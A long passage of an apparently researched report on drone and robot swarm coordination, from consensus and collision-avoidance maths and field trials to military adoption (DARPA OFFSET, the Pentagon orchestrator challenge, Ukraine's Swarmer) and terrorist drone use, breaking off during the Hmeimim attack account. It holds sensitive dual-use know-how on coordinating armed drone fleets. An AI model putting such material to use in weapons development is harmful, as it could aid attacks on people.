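$$L_{\text{line}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad L_{\text{all}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3 for the line, and 0, 3 and 3 for the fully connected group. Each step multiplies the part of the disagreement that belongs to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \varepsilon\lambda$. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the average, which stays at 4. When the step size is small enough, the part that belongs to the second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, disappears most slowly. For the line, $\lambda_2 = 1$, so two-thirds of that part remains after each step. For the fully connected group, $\lambda_2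 = 3$, so none remains after the first step.

Long chains are much slower. For $n$ robots in a line,

$$\lambda_2 = 2\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

With the same step size, ten robots in a line need about 21 steps to halve the slowest part of their disagreement, and 30 robots need about 190. At one update a second, the 30 robots would take more than three minutes. The network could also realistically split in two, in which case $\lambda_2$ is zero and the halves may settle on different values. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) simulates 34 drones, and in its hardest setting, short radio range and 50 percent message loss can break the group into disconnected parts.

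Larger steps speed up agreement only to a point. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the robots overshoot by more each time and their values diverge. In a fully connected group of 30, the largest eigenvalue is 30, so $\varepsilon$ must stay below 1/15. Delay makes overshooting more likely because each robot corrects for a difference that may no longer exist. The usual remedy is a smaller step, which slows agreement.

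A lost message can also change the result. Suppose two robots hold the values 0 and 3, and only the first receives the other's value. With $\varepsilon = 1/3$, their values become 1 and 3, so the average rises from 1.5 to 2. They can still agree later, but on a different number. Measurement errors have a similar effect, and if the errors continue, the robots can agree only to within the size of the error.

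### From three rules to thirty drones

Craig Reynolds's flocking model, published in 1987 for computer animation, needs only three rules. *An adaptive weighting mechanism for Reynolds rules-based flocking control scheme* defines them as separation, where each member steers away from close neighbours; alignment, where it matches its neighbours' average velocity; and cohesion, where it moves towards their average position. Alignment is thus consensus on velocity, and cohesion is consensus on position. Without separation, cohesion would bring the whole flock to a single point.

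A programmer can write these rules in an afternoon, but has to decide how much weight to give each one. The same paper points out that someone has to tune fixed weights by hand for each scenario.

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) made the search automatic in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*. Their drones repel one another when they come too close, and the push grows as the gap shrinks. The alignment rule takes braking distance into account. Leaving out the corrections for low speed and for stopping short of the neighbour, the speed difference it allows between two drones a distance $r$ apart is

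$$\Delta v_{\max} \approx \sqrt{2ar}$$

where $a$ is the acceleration they can manage. At 2 metres per second squared, drones 16 metres apart may differ by 8 metres per second, but at 4 metres the limit is 4. There is no cohesion rule. Virtual walls keep the flock together by turning drones back at the edge of the flying area.

The model has 11 parameters to tune. For each flying speed, an evolutionary algorithm tested 15,000 combinations, each in a simulated ten-minute flight. Each search took between two and six days on a supercomputer. The researchers then changed some of the values by hand. The highest-scoring values produced a dense flock, so the researchers strengthened the repulsion to leave more room for error.

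Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters in the field at one altitude, inside a square of 200 to 260 metres, at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second, without a ground station directing them. The drones' satellite positions were off by 2 to 3 metres, and communication could drop out for about a second. No drones collided in the flights they present, each of which lasted 10 to 15 minutes. A drone's nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 metres away on average, and the closest pair came within about 5 to 15 metres. This spacing is loose by the standards of a light show but reasonable here, because at 8 metres per second a position report that is one second old is wrong by 8 metres, before any satellite error.

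Delay mattered more at higher speeds. In simulations of 100 drones flying at 32 metres per second with a one-second delay, the flock averaged 3.5 collisions per run. Shortening the delay eliminated the collisions, provided the radios reached more than about 240 metres.

Vásárhelyi and colleagues list environmental monitoring, search and rescue, forest fires and farming among the possible uses of the technology. They have published their simulation code, and a US Air Force grant helped pay for the research. The researchers say that their drones have never had a military application, and they compare the technology to a knife, which people can use for good or bad. Coordination research with civilian uses can therefore receive military funding before anyone has adapted it for military purposes.

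A later experiment shows that tuned values carry over poorly from one setting to another. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten drones near Bordeaux in gusts of up to 33 kilometres an hour. Each drone responded to its two most influential neighbours, and a single number, the alignment gain, set how strongly it matched their direction. The drones milled about in a loose group at a low gain and all flew in the same direction at a high gain. The group took about 5 seconds to line up when the gain rose and about 15 seconds to loosen when it fell.

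In simulation, the change between these two states came at gains of 0.05 to 0.075, but outdoors it came at 0.1 to 0.2. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their simplified model of how the drones fly. Twenty simulated drones also needed a substantially stronger gain than ten to become equally aligned. Someone who uses the published equations and values on different drones, or on more of them, may well get a different kind of flock.

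### Sharing the work of avoiding a collision

Drones in a flock head the same way, whereas delivery drones with separate destinations keep crossing each other's paths. Balázs and Vásárhelyi (2018) argue in *Coordinated dense aerial traffic with self-driving drones* that coordinating drones with separate destinations is much harder, though it has received less attention. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2024) report a decentralised solution in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, which was safe and efficient in realistic simulations. Flocking could reduce the number of crossings. In *Applying Visual Separation Principles to UAV Flocking* (Sachs, 2018), a traffic service treats a whole flock as one vehicle and sends instructions to a lead drone, much as air traffic controllers can do with a formation of aircraft.

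Where paths do cross, a common method is reciprocal collision avoidance, which Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed. Each robot works out which velocities would lead to a collision and makes half the change needed to avoid one, assuming the other robot will make the other half. If each made the full change, both would find the way clear, return to their original courses and have to dodge again.

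Suppose two survey drones approach head-on at 5 metres per second each. They are 40 metres apart and must pass at least 4 metres from each other. The smallest change in their relative velocity that achieves this is

$$u = v_{\text{closing}} \cdot \frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d} = 10 \cdot \frac{4}{40} = 1 \text{ metre per second}$$

Each drone therefore changes its velocity by half a metre per second, almost entirely sideways, and the two move to opposite sides. If they meet exactly head-on, they also need a convention, such as both keeping right.

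If each position could be wrong by 3 metres, the planned gap has to grow from 4 metres to 10, and the required change rises to 2.5 metres per second. If the data are also one second old, the drones may be only 30 metres apart when the software places them 40 metres apart, and the required change rises to 3.3 metres per second. In the original case, if one drone never receives the other's position and keeps straight on, the other still makes only its half of the change, so they pass about 2 metres apart instead of 4 unless a later message gets through.

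Each additional neighbour rules out more of a robot's possible velocities, and in a crowd there may be none left. In simulations for *On-board communication-based relative localization for collision avoidance in Micro Air Vehicle teams*, groups of three small drones consistently collided sooner than pairs did, because the airspace was more crowded and the sets of forbidden velocities overlapped, leaving less room to manoeuvre.

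In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested a more cautious method outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it. If another drone's box overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers. Stopping takes more time than sidestepping, but it doesn't rely on the other drone to help avoid the collision. The tests comprised 140 vehicle flights, including six with eight drones in the air at once. To provoke a collision, a ground station sent all the drones to the same point at the same altitude, as a faulty command might, but none collided.

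They did so even though each drone received only about 60 percent of the messages it should have, a rate that Phillips and colleagues consider dangerous for a safety system. The long look-ahead helps make up for lost messages. If losses were independent, a drone would miss four consecutive messages from a neighbour about 2.6 percent of the time, and even then it would have an older box that was valid for a little longer. Real losses often come in bursts, so the true figure may be higher. Messages that did arrive typically took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds in the first round of tests, and the slowest in the second round took almost 2.8 seconds.

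The bottleneck was the radio network rather than computing power. By Phillips and colleagues' estimate, the small computer on each drone could check nearly 4,000 neighbours within the half second, but the network would fail with far fewer. A better radio would help, although the more capable models they considered use enough power to cut flight times severely.

### Where the computing happens

Few researchers test their methods outdoors. Phillips and colleagues looked at 330 recent papers on robot swarms and multi-robot systems and found that 8 percent included an outdoor experiment and only 1 percent included an outdoor flight of more than three drones.

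Indoor results can be misleading because equipment in the room supplies the position data. *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open-source design for drones and their software, kept six drones within an average of 7.5 centimetres of their planned paths. They flew in an 8-by-8-metre arena where cameras tracked them. Vásárhelyi and colleagues' satellite positions had errors roughly 30 times as large.

Drones can also carry their own sensors. In 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew ten drones through a dense bamboo forest. Each had stereo cameras and an onboard computer that processed the images and communicated with the other drones, according to DroneXL (2022). Unlike in an open field, drones in a forest have to detect trunks and branches as well as each other, and they have much less room to keep apart. ScienceAlert mentions conservation mapping and disaster relief as possible uses.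 In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), four drones flew outdoors using laser scanners instead of an external positioning system, and shared their predicted paths by radio.

Other experiments use decentralised algorithms but still depend on a central system. *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) describes five DJI Mini 3 drones, a consumer model, flying in formation over a football field in Toulouse. The method uses only each drone's two nearest neighbours, but a ground computer did the calculations for all five and sent commands back through their handheld controllers. Verdoucq and colleagues ran a separate controller for each drone, but the commands had to pass through the control centre of Dronisos, the light-show company that supplied the drones.

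For anyone who wants to restrict this technology, how the drones are connected matters more than what the group is called. A group that flies through a ground station depends on that computer, its radio links and usually some manufacturer's software. In the Toulouse flights, DJI's developer software let the drones report their state at most ten times a second. A group like the one in the bamboo forest doesn't depend on a ground station, but each drone needs better sensors and a more powerful computer.

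### Learned rules and written orders

Vásárhelyi and colleagues' evolutionary search adjusted 11 numbers in formulas that people had written. A learned policy replaces the formulas with a neural network that turns a robot's sensor data directly into its next movement. Developers usually train the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, which rewards progress and penalises collisions over very many attempts. Training can use data on the whole group, but in operation each robot runs its own copy of the network on local data.

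Training a network in simulation can produce behaviour that nobody would have thought to program, and the finished network runs quickly. But errors in the simulator carry over into the network's behaviour. Verdoucq and colleagues could see which number had shifted when their flock changed state at the wrong gain outdoors. A network, however, may have many thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to alignment or spacing, so the usual remedy is more training in a better simulator.

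Language models turn an operator's order into goals, and conventional software can then assign those goals and plan the routes, as in Sautenkov and colleagues' system. Excluding image-recognition failures, its drones missed the incident in five simulated missions (about 2 percent), possibly because the places to visit were poorly chosen. The fixed allocation code partly explains this low figure.

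Spoken orders add another step that can go wrong. If speech recognition got 95 percent of orders right and the planner handled 98 percent of those correctly, about 93 percent of orders would produce the right plan. Ordinary code can easily catch some of the errors, such as a waypoint outside the survey area or a route longer than the battery allows. It cannot detect that an otherwise valid plan is for the wrong street, so the operator still has to check the map before take-off.

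## How the software reached armed forces

Armed forces have obtained coordination software mainly by reusing open code, buying products that companies also sell to civilians, paying firms to develop it, and drawing on researchers and their publications. Few systems have a single origin. A military drone group may run free software on commercial vehicles, with a coordination layer from a defence contractor and a method from a university. This mixture matters for export control because a government can refuse a licence for the contractor's program but can do little to restrict a file that anyone can download.

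### Open code beneath military systems

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a free set of programs and message formats that let the parts of a robot exchange data. Righetti and Boulanin note that it began as civilian software and now supports the development of military robots through ROS-M, a version for military users. They also report that Ukrainian manufacturers widely use Betaflight, an open-source flight controller for small multirotor drones, in drones built for one-way attacks.

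ROS carries messages, and Betaflight keeps one drone stable. Both save a military developer a great deal of work, but neither coordinates robots, so someone still has to write or buy the software that makes the vehicles work as a group.

In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues describe in unusual detail how their team at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman used ROS in a military system called RISE. The company built RISE for OFFSET, a programme on offensive swarms run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. ROS messages carried orders at every level, from the operator's command down to a vehicle's motors. The engineers call ROS an absolute necessity and say they would choose it again.

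RISE also drew on the open autopilot projects. Its vehicles used flight controllers such as the Pixhawk, an open hardware design that can run either PX4 or ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots. When the team added a winged aircraft that takes off vertically, it tested the new software in ArduPilot's simulator. The team could update the software on 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes using Docker and Ansible, which ordinary companies use to manage their servers.

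Open coordination code also existed, but the team wrote its own coordination layer. ROS2swarm, a package for programming group behaviour, had run on six robots. Taranta and colleagues are "quite certain" that it could not support 150 or more, because it relies on the standard ROS 2 messaging that had already failed in their tests. RISE uses a great deal of open code, but the military additions are not open. Northrop Grumman and the US government maintain the software, and outsiders have to ask for access.

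Language models add a newer kind of reuse. According to Righetti and Boulanin, the US and Chinese militaries both reportedly use Llama, a family of models that Meta released for download. Sautenkov and colleagues' system uses a language model to turn an order into goals for a fleet, but military use of Llama is not evidence that either military uses it this way. Similarly, the Chinese army can read Zhejiang University's published work on flying drones through a bamboo forest, but this does not show that it has built anything from that work.

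### One product for civilian and military buyers

Lorenz Meier, who started the open autopilot project PX4 at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, co-founded Auterion to sell a supported version of it. The company's customers came to include both commercial drone makers and armed forces. In 2025 Auterion introduced Nemyx, which coordinates drones from different manufacturers as one group. Nemyx is the company's own product, but the PX4 autopilot beneath it remains public. A buyer who cannot get Nemyx can therefore still use PX4, but would have to replace the coordination layer.

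The US Army is trying out another civilian product with few changes. The Defense Department has more than 150,000 ordinary vehicles, such as cars, vans and trucks, and since November 2026 the Army has been testing commercial self-driving vehicles on its bases as possible replacements. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the tests are part of a challenge with up to $30 million in prizes and that five teams reached the testing stage. One is Applied Intuition, which also leads a team in the Pentagon's contest for software to command drones. Two others pair a defence-oriented company with a civilian one: Forterra with May Mobility, and Overland AI with Gatik.

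A military base is a good place to start using self-driving vehicles, for much the same reasons as a warehouse. The owner controls the roads and can approve the routes. Even so, human drivers spend the first few weeks collecting map data. The vehicles are mostly a test of self-driving, and dispatching them is fairly ordinary fleet management. But a military customer may want civilian software for an entirely civilian task, such as running a shuttle bus, and an export rule that refused all military buyers would block that too.

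### OFFSET: one operator, 174 vehicles

OFFSET mainly contributed outdoor testing on a scale that few researchers can afford. DARPA paid two teams to build complete systems and brought in small companies and university groups to add parts. Northrop Grumman's team tested its system, RISE, at five military training ranges over four years. For the last experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, it brought 274 vehicles: 158 quadcopters, 97 wheeled rovers and 19 winged aircraft. By the end, one operator was controlling 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

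The usual way to estimate how many robots one person can handle is a quantity called fan-out. If a robot needs the operator's attention for a time $IT$ and can then work alone for a time $NT$ before its performance becomes unacceptable, then

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

If each command takes 10 seconds and a robot can then work unattended for 110 seconds, one operator can handle 12 robots, the top of the eight-to-12 range that Taranta and colleagues cite from earlier research. To handle 174 this way, the operator would have to leave each robot unattended for about 29 minutes between commands.

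RISE avoids the limit by letting the operator direct many robots with one command. The operator draws shapes on a map, such as an area to survey or a route to follow, and the software divides the work among the robots. If a 10-second command covers 30 vehicles, each takes only a third of a second of the operator's time, and the time each must run unattended falls to about a minute. In one run at Fort Campbell, the operator sent out all the available vehicles with nine commands and 14 drawn shapes.

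But the operator had a lot of help. A commander decided what the group should do, an engineer watched the network and the vehicles' condition, and a field officer ran the ground crew. Eight or nine people deployed, recovered and repaired vehicles, and an engineer from the radio company helped with the network. Including the operator, that makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 13 vehicles per person. Everyone on the core team was an expert on the system. The ratio of 174 to one describes the workload at one laptop, but an army deciding how many soldiers it could spare would need the ratio for the whole team.

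The software also had a fairly good map of the site. The organisers supplied data on kerbs, walls and power lines, and the team had modelled the buildings beforehand. The trees were missing from the map, so the operator had to mark them by hand as places to avoid. Printed markers that the robots' cameras could read stood in for most of the people and objects the robots had to find. In one run, 100 vehicles detected about 600 markers in the first 20 minutes. That is good coverage, but reading a printed marker is much easier than recognising the person or object it represents.

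The team started with ordinary Wi-Fi, which left large dead zones among the concrete buildings. It then bought commercial mesh radios from Rajant, which let vehicles relay one another's messages. These fixed the coverage, but the standard ROS 2 messaging flooded the shared channel once there were more than a few tens of vehicles. Even with help from the messaging vendor's engineers, the team could not make it work for hundreds, so it wrote a replacement. The new software sends one message to a whole group rather than a separate copy to each of 200 or more recipients, and guarantees delivery only for messages that need it.

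Positioning was harder to fix. The ground vehicles could not locate themselves or move precisely enough to enter buildings on their own. The team took part mainly in the first of the exercise's four phases, which consisted of deploying the vehicles and gathering information. At times the operator had no useful work for the group, and robots sat idle. Taranta and colleagues attribute this mainly to faulty hardware and insufficient automation on the vehicles, and expect better hardware and new software to solve it.

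Mesh radios had removed the single point of failure from the network, but the coordination layer still had one. RISE divides work by auction. The robots bid for each job according to their distance, battery and condition, and a central program picks the winners. The engineers chose a central auctioneer because it made assignments predictable and kept radio traffic down. However, if that program fails or loses contact with a vehicle, that vehicle cannot receive new jobs. In an earlier experiment, another company, Heron Systems, had successfully replaced the central auction with a decentralised one, so that a robot could receive tasks through its neighbours. The team later planned to run its own task software on the vehicles too.

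Another addition, a trailer from Sentien Robotics, addressed the crowding at depots that path planning has to deal with. The trailer stored, charged and launched drones automatically from two rooftop pads. It completed the full cycle at Fort Campbell, but its two pads suited a few drones flying in rotation better than a large group taking off together.

OFFSET therefore showed that one person can send out and redirect more than 150 vehicles on a prepared site, a narrower result than its aims suggest. Taranta and colleagues write that a swarm may make a mission several orders of magnitude more effective, but the experiment did not compare RISE with soldiers using single drones, or measure whether the group could finish the later phases.

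### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

OFFSET paid contractors to build a research system, while in January 2026 the Pentagon offered prizes for something closer to a finished product. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, announced the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DIU, 2026). They offered up to $100 million for "market-ready" software that could turn an order given by voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet. Companies had 12 days to apply. Those selected would go through a series of increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they failed one. DIU promised follow-on contracts to companies that could show their software working.

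Unlike a contract for a particular drone, the challenge requires software that works with any vehicle. VDA 5050 and Open-RMF address the civilian version of this problem in warehouses and hospitals. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes how the US Army has tackled the same problem through Operation Jailbreak, an initiative in which it asked defence companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the systems could communicate.

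Four leading AI laboratories were involved in the challenge at some point, with different outcomes. A joint proposal from SpaceX and xAI was among those selected, according to Bloomberg reporting in ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026). OpenAI was a partner in two selected bids from defence technology companies, one led by Applied Intuition. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

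Google was selected and then withdrew. It notified the government on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The fuller text in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company had "decided not to pursue a bid". This is hard to reconcile with the account of people briefed on the matter, who said that the bid had already succeeded. The same report lists Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, among the companies selected.

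Anthropic applied but was not selected, and Bloomberg could not establish why. According to ThePrint, Anthropic's proposal used the Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet. It excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions, and provided for human oversight. Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon at the time over limits on military use of its models. One person familiar with the bid said the company did not think the proposal crossed those limits, because a human could still monitor and stop the system.

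The laboratories mainly offered the top layer, which turns an order in ordinary language into a set of tasks. Anthropic also proposed to coordinate the fleet, but OpenAI's part was reportedly limited to translating orders. A specialist defence company can supply the lower layers and switch language models if a supplier leaves. Google's withdrawal may have deprived the Pentagon of a strong competitor, but the contest continued.

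Bloomberg reported that the work would run in five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. The later phases would include sharing information about targets, so the challenge covers more than keeping vehicles out of one another's way. In November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme. The announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), names no winners and says results will follow when the challenge is complete. It gives no number of vehicles, error rate or measure of the operator's workload. The public record so far shows that the Pentagon wants this software and has companies working on it, but not how well any of it works.

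The organisation around the software is changing faster. Taranta and colleagues noted in 2023 that the US military had no occupational speciality for swarm operators. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced new career specialities for autonomous warfare and a dedicated command, which the department hopes to establish in October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an interim team called Project Agincourt will prepare for the new command. One of the team's two leaders, the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, also spoke for the orchestrator programme in November.

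### People and published methods

Some transfers between civilian and military work leave no purchase order or download record. Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET for DARPA, had earlier worked on a system in which two people controlled 50 drones. Taranta and colleagues describe that system as a direct predecessor of OFFSET. The programme's way of breaking a mission into group manoeuvres, single-robot behaviours and basic algorithms also drew on experiments at the Naval Postgraduate School. These methods moved from one military institution to another, so a control on civilian exports would not have covered them.

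The interface has more civilian origins. RISE recognises the operator's drawings with a program called Jackknife, which Eugene Taranta and colleagues published in 2017 as a general tool for gestures made with a mouse, a pen or a hand. It can learn a new gesture from a single example. Earlier researchers had borrowed from the computer games *Warcraft* and *StarCraft*, in which a player can direct a whole army with a few clicks, and Taranta and colleagues cite that work as an example of how to reduce the operator's load. The RISE interface runs on Unity, a commercial game engine.

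The team also had access to published research on auctions. Taranta and colleagues cite work by Johnson, Ponda, Choi and How on decentralised task allocation, then explain why they preferred a central auctioneer. Reading a paper can save months of work even when the reader rejects its method, and export records would not show this benefit.

Armed forces have also funded civilian research, as the US Air Force did with a grant for Vásárhelyi and colleagues' work on flocking. It is difficult to say when a project's methods become military if the project serves both soldiers and first responders, as STEADFAST does in the Netherlands.

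### Swarmer in Ukraine

Swarmer, a company with Ukrainian origins, sells software that lets drones from different manufacturers work together. Soldiers have used it regularly in combat, unlike OFFSET's software, but with far fewer vehicles than OFFSET used.

SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, gives the best idea of the usual scale. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than a hundred times in a year. Most missions involved three drones, some involved as many as eight, and tests had reached 25. Analysts called this the first known routine use of swarming in combat.

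People choose the objective, and Swarmer says that human operators must authorise any attack. Once the drones are in the air, the software plans the route, and the drones coordinate which of them acts and when. A person approves the use of force, but its timing can depend on messages between the drones, so the division between human and machine control is less clear than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

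If the company's figures are right, the software substantially reduces the crew needed for a mission. The company's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One that the crew fell from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator (*This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*). A typical group has three drones, so this is still one person per drone, far from the 174 drones per person in the OFFSET test.

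Kupriienko gave a total of more than 70,000 operations in September 2025, and a later Swarmer release reported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Both figures should be treated with caution because they come from the company, which was selling shares to the public in the United States and so had a commercial interest in a high number. DroneXL (2026) described the resulting data as a competitive asset if the numbers hold up to scrutiny.

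At the officer's rate of a hundred missions a year, about 500 units would have had to fly throughout the period from April 2024 to September 2025 to reach 70,000 missions. Other units may well use the software much more often. But the total may also include missions in which the software helped a single drone, so it may overstate the number of group flights.

Early on, Swarmer's drones sent one another so much information that they overloaded the network, a problem the engineers at Northrop Grumman had also faced. The two teams worked with very different vehicles, and one had a handful while the other had more than a hundred, but both found that adding messages could make coordination worse.

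In 2025 Kupriienko said the company aimed to raise the number in a single swarm into the hundreds and add ground robots. Kryzhanivska interviewed the company in spring 2026 for *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) and found clear progress, but nobody was willing to predict when the shift to such systems would be complete.

### Systems built for armed forces

Some military coordination software was developed for military use from the start. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, and it is buying the control software separately. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reports that six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software. This software has to suit the aircraft, the pilots and the Air Force's radios and procedures, so no delivery company has an equivalent product that the Air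 Force could simply install.

Several defence companies already sell software close to what the orchestrator challenge requires. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* gives Anduril's Lattice as an example. It combines data from many sensors into one picture and lets operators give autonomous systems high-level tasks. Shield AI's Hivemind and Palantir's Gotham could provide other parts of an orchestrator. These companies may use open libraries and hire from universities, but they designed the products for military customers. Restricting the sale of civilian fleet managers would have little effect on them.

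In Europe, official plans for such systems are advancing faster than a shared understanding of what they can do. The British government promises in its Defence Investment Plan to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that people often cite swarming as an important future capability with little understanding of what is possible today. SAN lists China, Russia, France and South Korea among the countries developing swarms, and cites a report of an Israeli swarm strike in Gaza in 2021. These examples show interest in swarms, but not whether the systems adjust to one another or merely fly at the same time.

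### Which of these are swarms?

Swarmer's three drones count as a swarm if the term means a group of robots that adjust to one another, because they exchange data and set the order of their actions among themselves. They would probably fail Vega and Nowzari's stricter test, which requires similar members, because the reconnaissance drone has a different role from the drones that follow it.

RISE is harder to classify as a swarm, although it has "swarming" in its name and has used up to 174 vehicles. Like the members of a swarm, its robots share what they detect and relay one another's messages, but a central program divides the work among them. Taranta and colleagues write that RISE is "more accurately" a multi-robot system, since researchers usually keep the word swarm for groups of similar robots with a biological inspiration. RISE would come closer to being a swarm if its vehicles used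 Heron's decentralised auction.

The orchestrator challenge may or may not produce swarms. In its launch announcement, DIU asked for a way of "understanding, tasking and coordinating" vehicles, and a central program that gave each vehicle its own route would satisfy much of that description. The announcement does not use the word "swarm", although Bloomberg's headlines call the challenge a drone swarm contest.

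Researchers disagree about how much the label "swarm" matters. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute said of the Ukrainian missions that even limited coordination among several drones is meaningful progress. Other researchers point out that the missions fall short of a fully autonomous swarm of hundreds reacting in real time. Both views fit the facts. The smallest of these groups best fits the term, so a licensing rule that used the number of vehicles as a sign of swarming would rank the cases in the wrong order.

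### How much came from civilian work

Comparing the layers of RISE is more informative than counting lines of code by origin, which would mislead because a short program can matter more than a long one. Taranta and colleagues do not make such a count.

| Layer of RISE | What the team used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Quadcopters, rovers and winged aircraft | Commercial suppliers |
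| Vehicle control | Pixhawk and MAVLink | Open civilian projects |
| Robot software | ROS and ROS 2, with added behaviours | Open code plus the team's own |
| Radios | Rajant mesh radios | Commercial supplier |
| Messages between vehicles | A new protocol built on open libraries | Mostly the team's own |
| Task allocation | A central auction | The team's own, using known methods |
| Operator's interface | Unity, Jackknife and map commands | Commercial and research software plus the team's own |

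Most of the parts came from civilian suppliers or open projects, but the team did most of the work of turning them into a coordinated group. It spent four years on the network, the interface, the task software and the vehicles' behaviour, and was still struggling with calibration and firmware at the end. Even nominally identical vehicles behaved differently. A foreign army could obtain nearly everything in the table's commercial and open rows and still be years away from a comparable system, although the published account of what went wrong might save it some time.

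Experience matters more in Ukraine's case. Swarmer says its missions have generated terabytes of data, which it uses to train models to perform like skilled pilots. A competitor could hire good programmers and read the same papers, but could not easily get those records. Amazon's navigation data give it a similar advantage with DeepFleet. Unlike warehouse developers, military developers also have to deal with opponents who jam radio links. Direct communication between drones makes them less vulnerable to jamming, according to SAN, but it also produces the extra traffic that overloaded Swarmer's network, so developers must balance jamming resistance against network load.

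Open code and commercial parts would make up a larger share of a simpler system, such as a group of three drones with commercial radios, because it would need far less networking than 174 vehicles among concrete buildings.

### From military work to civilian use

Knowledge also passes from military to civilian projects. Taranta and colleagues expect swarms to help with disaster response and farming, and they published RISE's design choices so that other engineers could use them. Because access to the software itself is restricted, these design lessons have reached civilians more readily than the code has.

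Anduril has tried to use a complete system for civilian work. In the summer of 2026 it entered a fleet of autonomous aircraft in the Alaska finals of XPRIZE Wildfire, a competition to find and fight fires quickly. Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that the fleet failed to detect either of its first two test fires. Anduril received $2.2 million for its technology, but nobody won the grand prize. The judges were testing the complete system, so the coordination software may not have caused the misses.

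## What criminals and armed groups have used

Nobody has publicly documented a criminal, terrorist or insurgent group using drones that coordinate with one another, as Swarmer's do in Ukraine. Such groups have carried out many hundreds of drone attacks, sometimes flying a dozen or more drones at once. Officials and reporters have called some of these attacks swarms, but their accounts include no technical evidence that the drones exchanged information.

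Most criminal flights involve one person flying one drone. Reports of "swarms" can refer to either parallel use or a coordinated group. In parallel use, several drones fly at once, each with its own pilot or a route set before take-off, and none adjusts to the others. In a coordinated group, the vehicles exchange information, directly or through a central program, and adjust to one another. Parallel use may involve coordination software if a program planned all the routes together, as for a light show, but people can also plan the routes one at a time.

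A witness can seldom tell by watching whether robots are coordinated or merely used in parallel, as with Vega and Nowzari's circling dots. Recovered code, flight logs, radio recordings or an operator's testimony could show which it was, but public reports rarely contain these.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State first killed with a drone in October 2016, and by spring 2017 it was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone attacks a month in Iraq and Syria, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, described a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew within 24 hours, with 12 overhead at one point.

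Those 12 drones are the closest the group came to a swarm, and Thomas did not say how it controlled them. Twelve pilots flying one drone each could have done what he described. A soldier near Raqqa told French journalists that two or three drones took turns attacking 15 or 16 times a day, so each drone made about five to eight attacks.

Rassler attributes the programme's importance more to cheap, replaceable devices and inventive use than to technical sophistication. In describing the group's tactics, he does not mention drones exchanging data. He traces purchases of drones and components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Danish authorities arrested several people for trying to buy drones to send to the group, according to The Cipher Brief's *Terrorists’ Use of Drones and Other Emerging Technologies*. By September 2017, monthly reported sightings of the group's drones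 had fallen to seven.

### The attack on Hmeimim

On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 drones attacked Russian forces in Syria, ten at the Hmeimim airbase and three at the naval facility in Tartus. Russia's defence ministry said that electronic warfare units stopped six, missiles destroyed the other seven, and the attack caused no casualties or damage.

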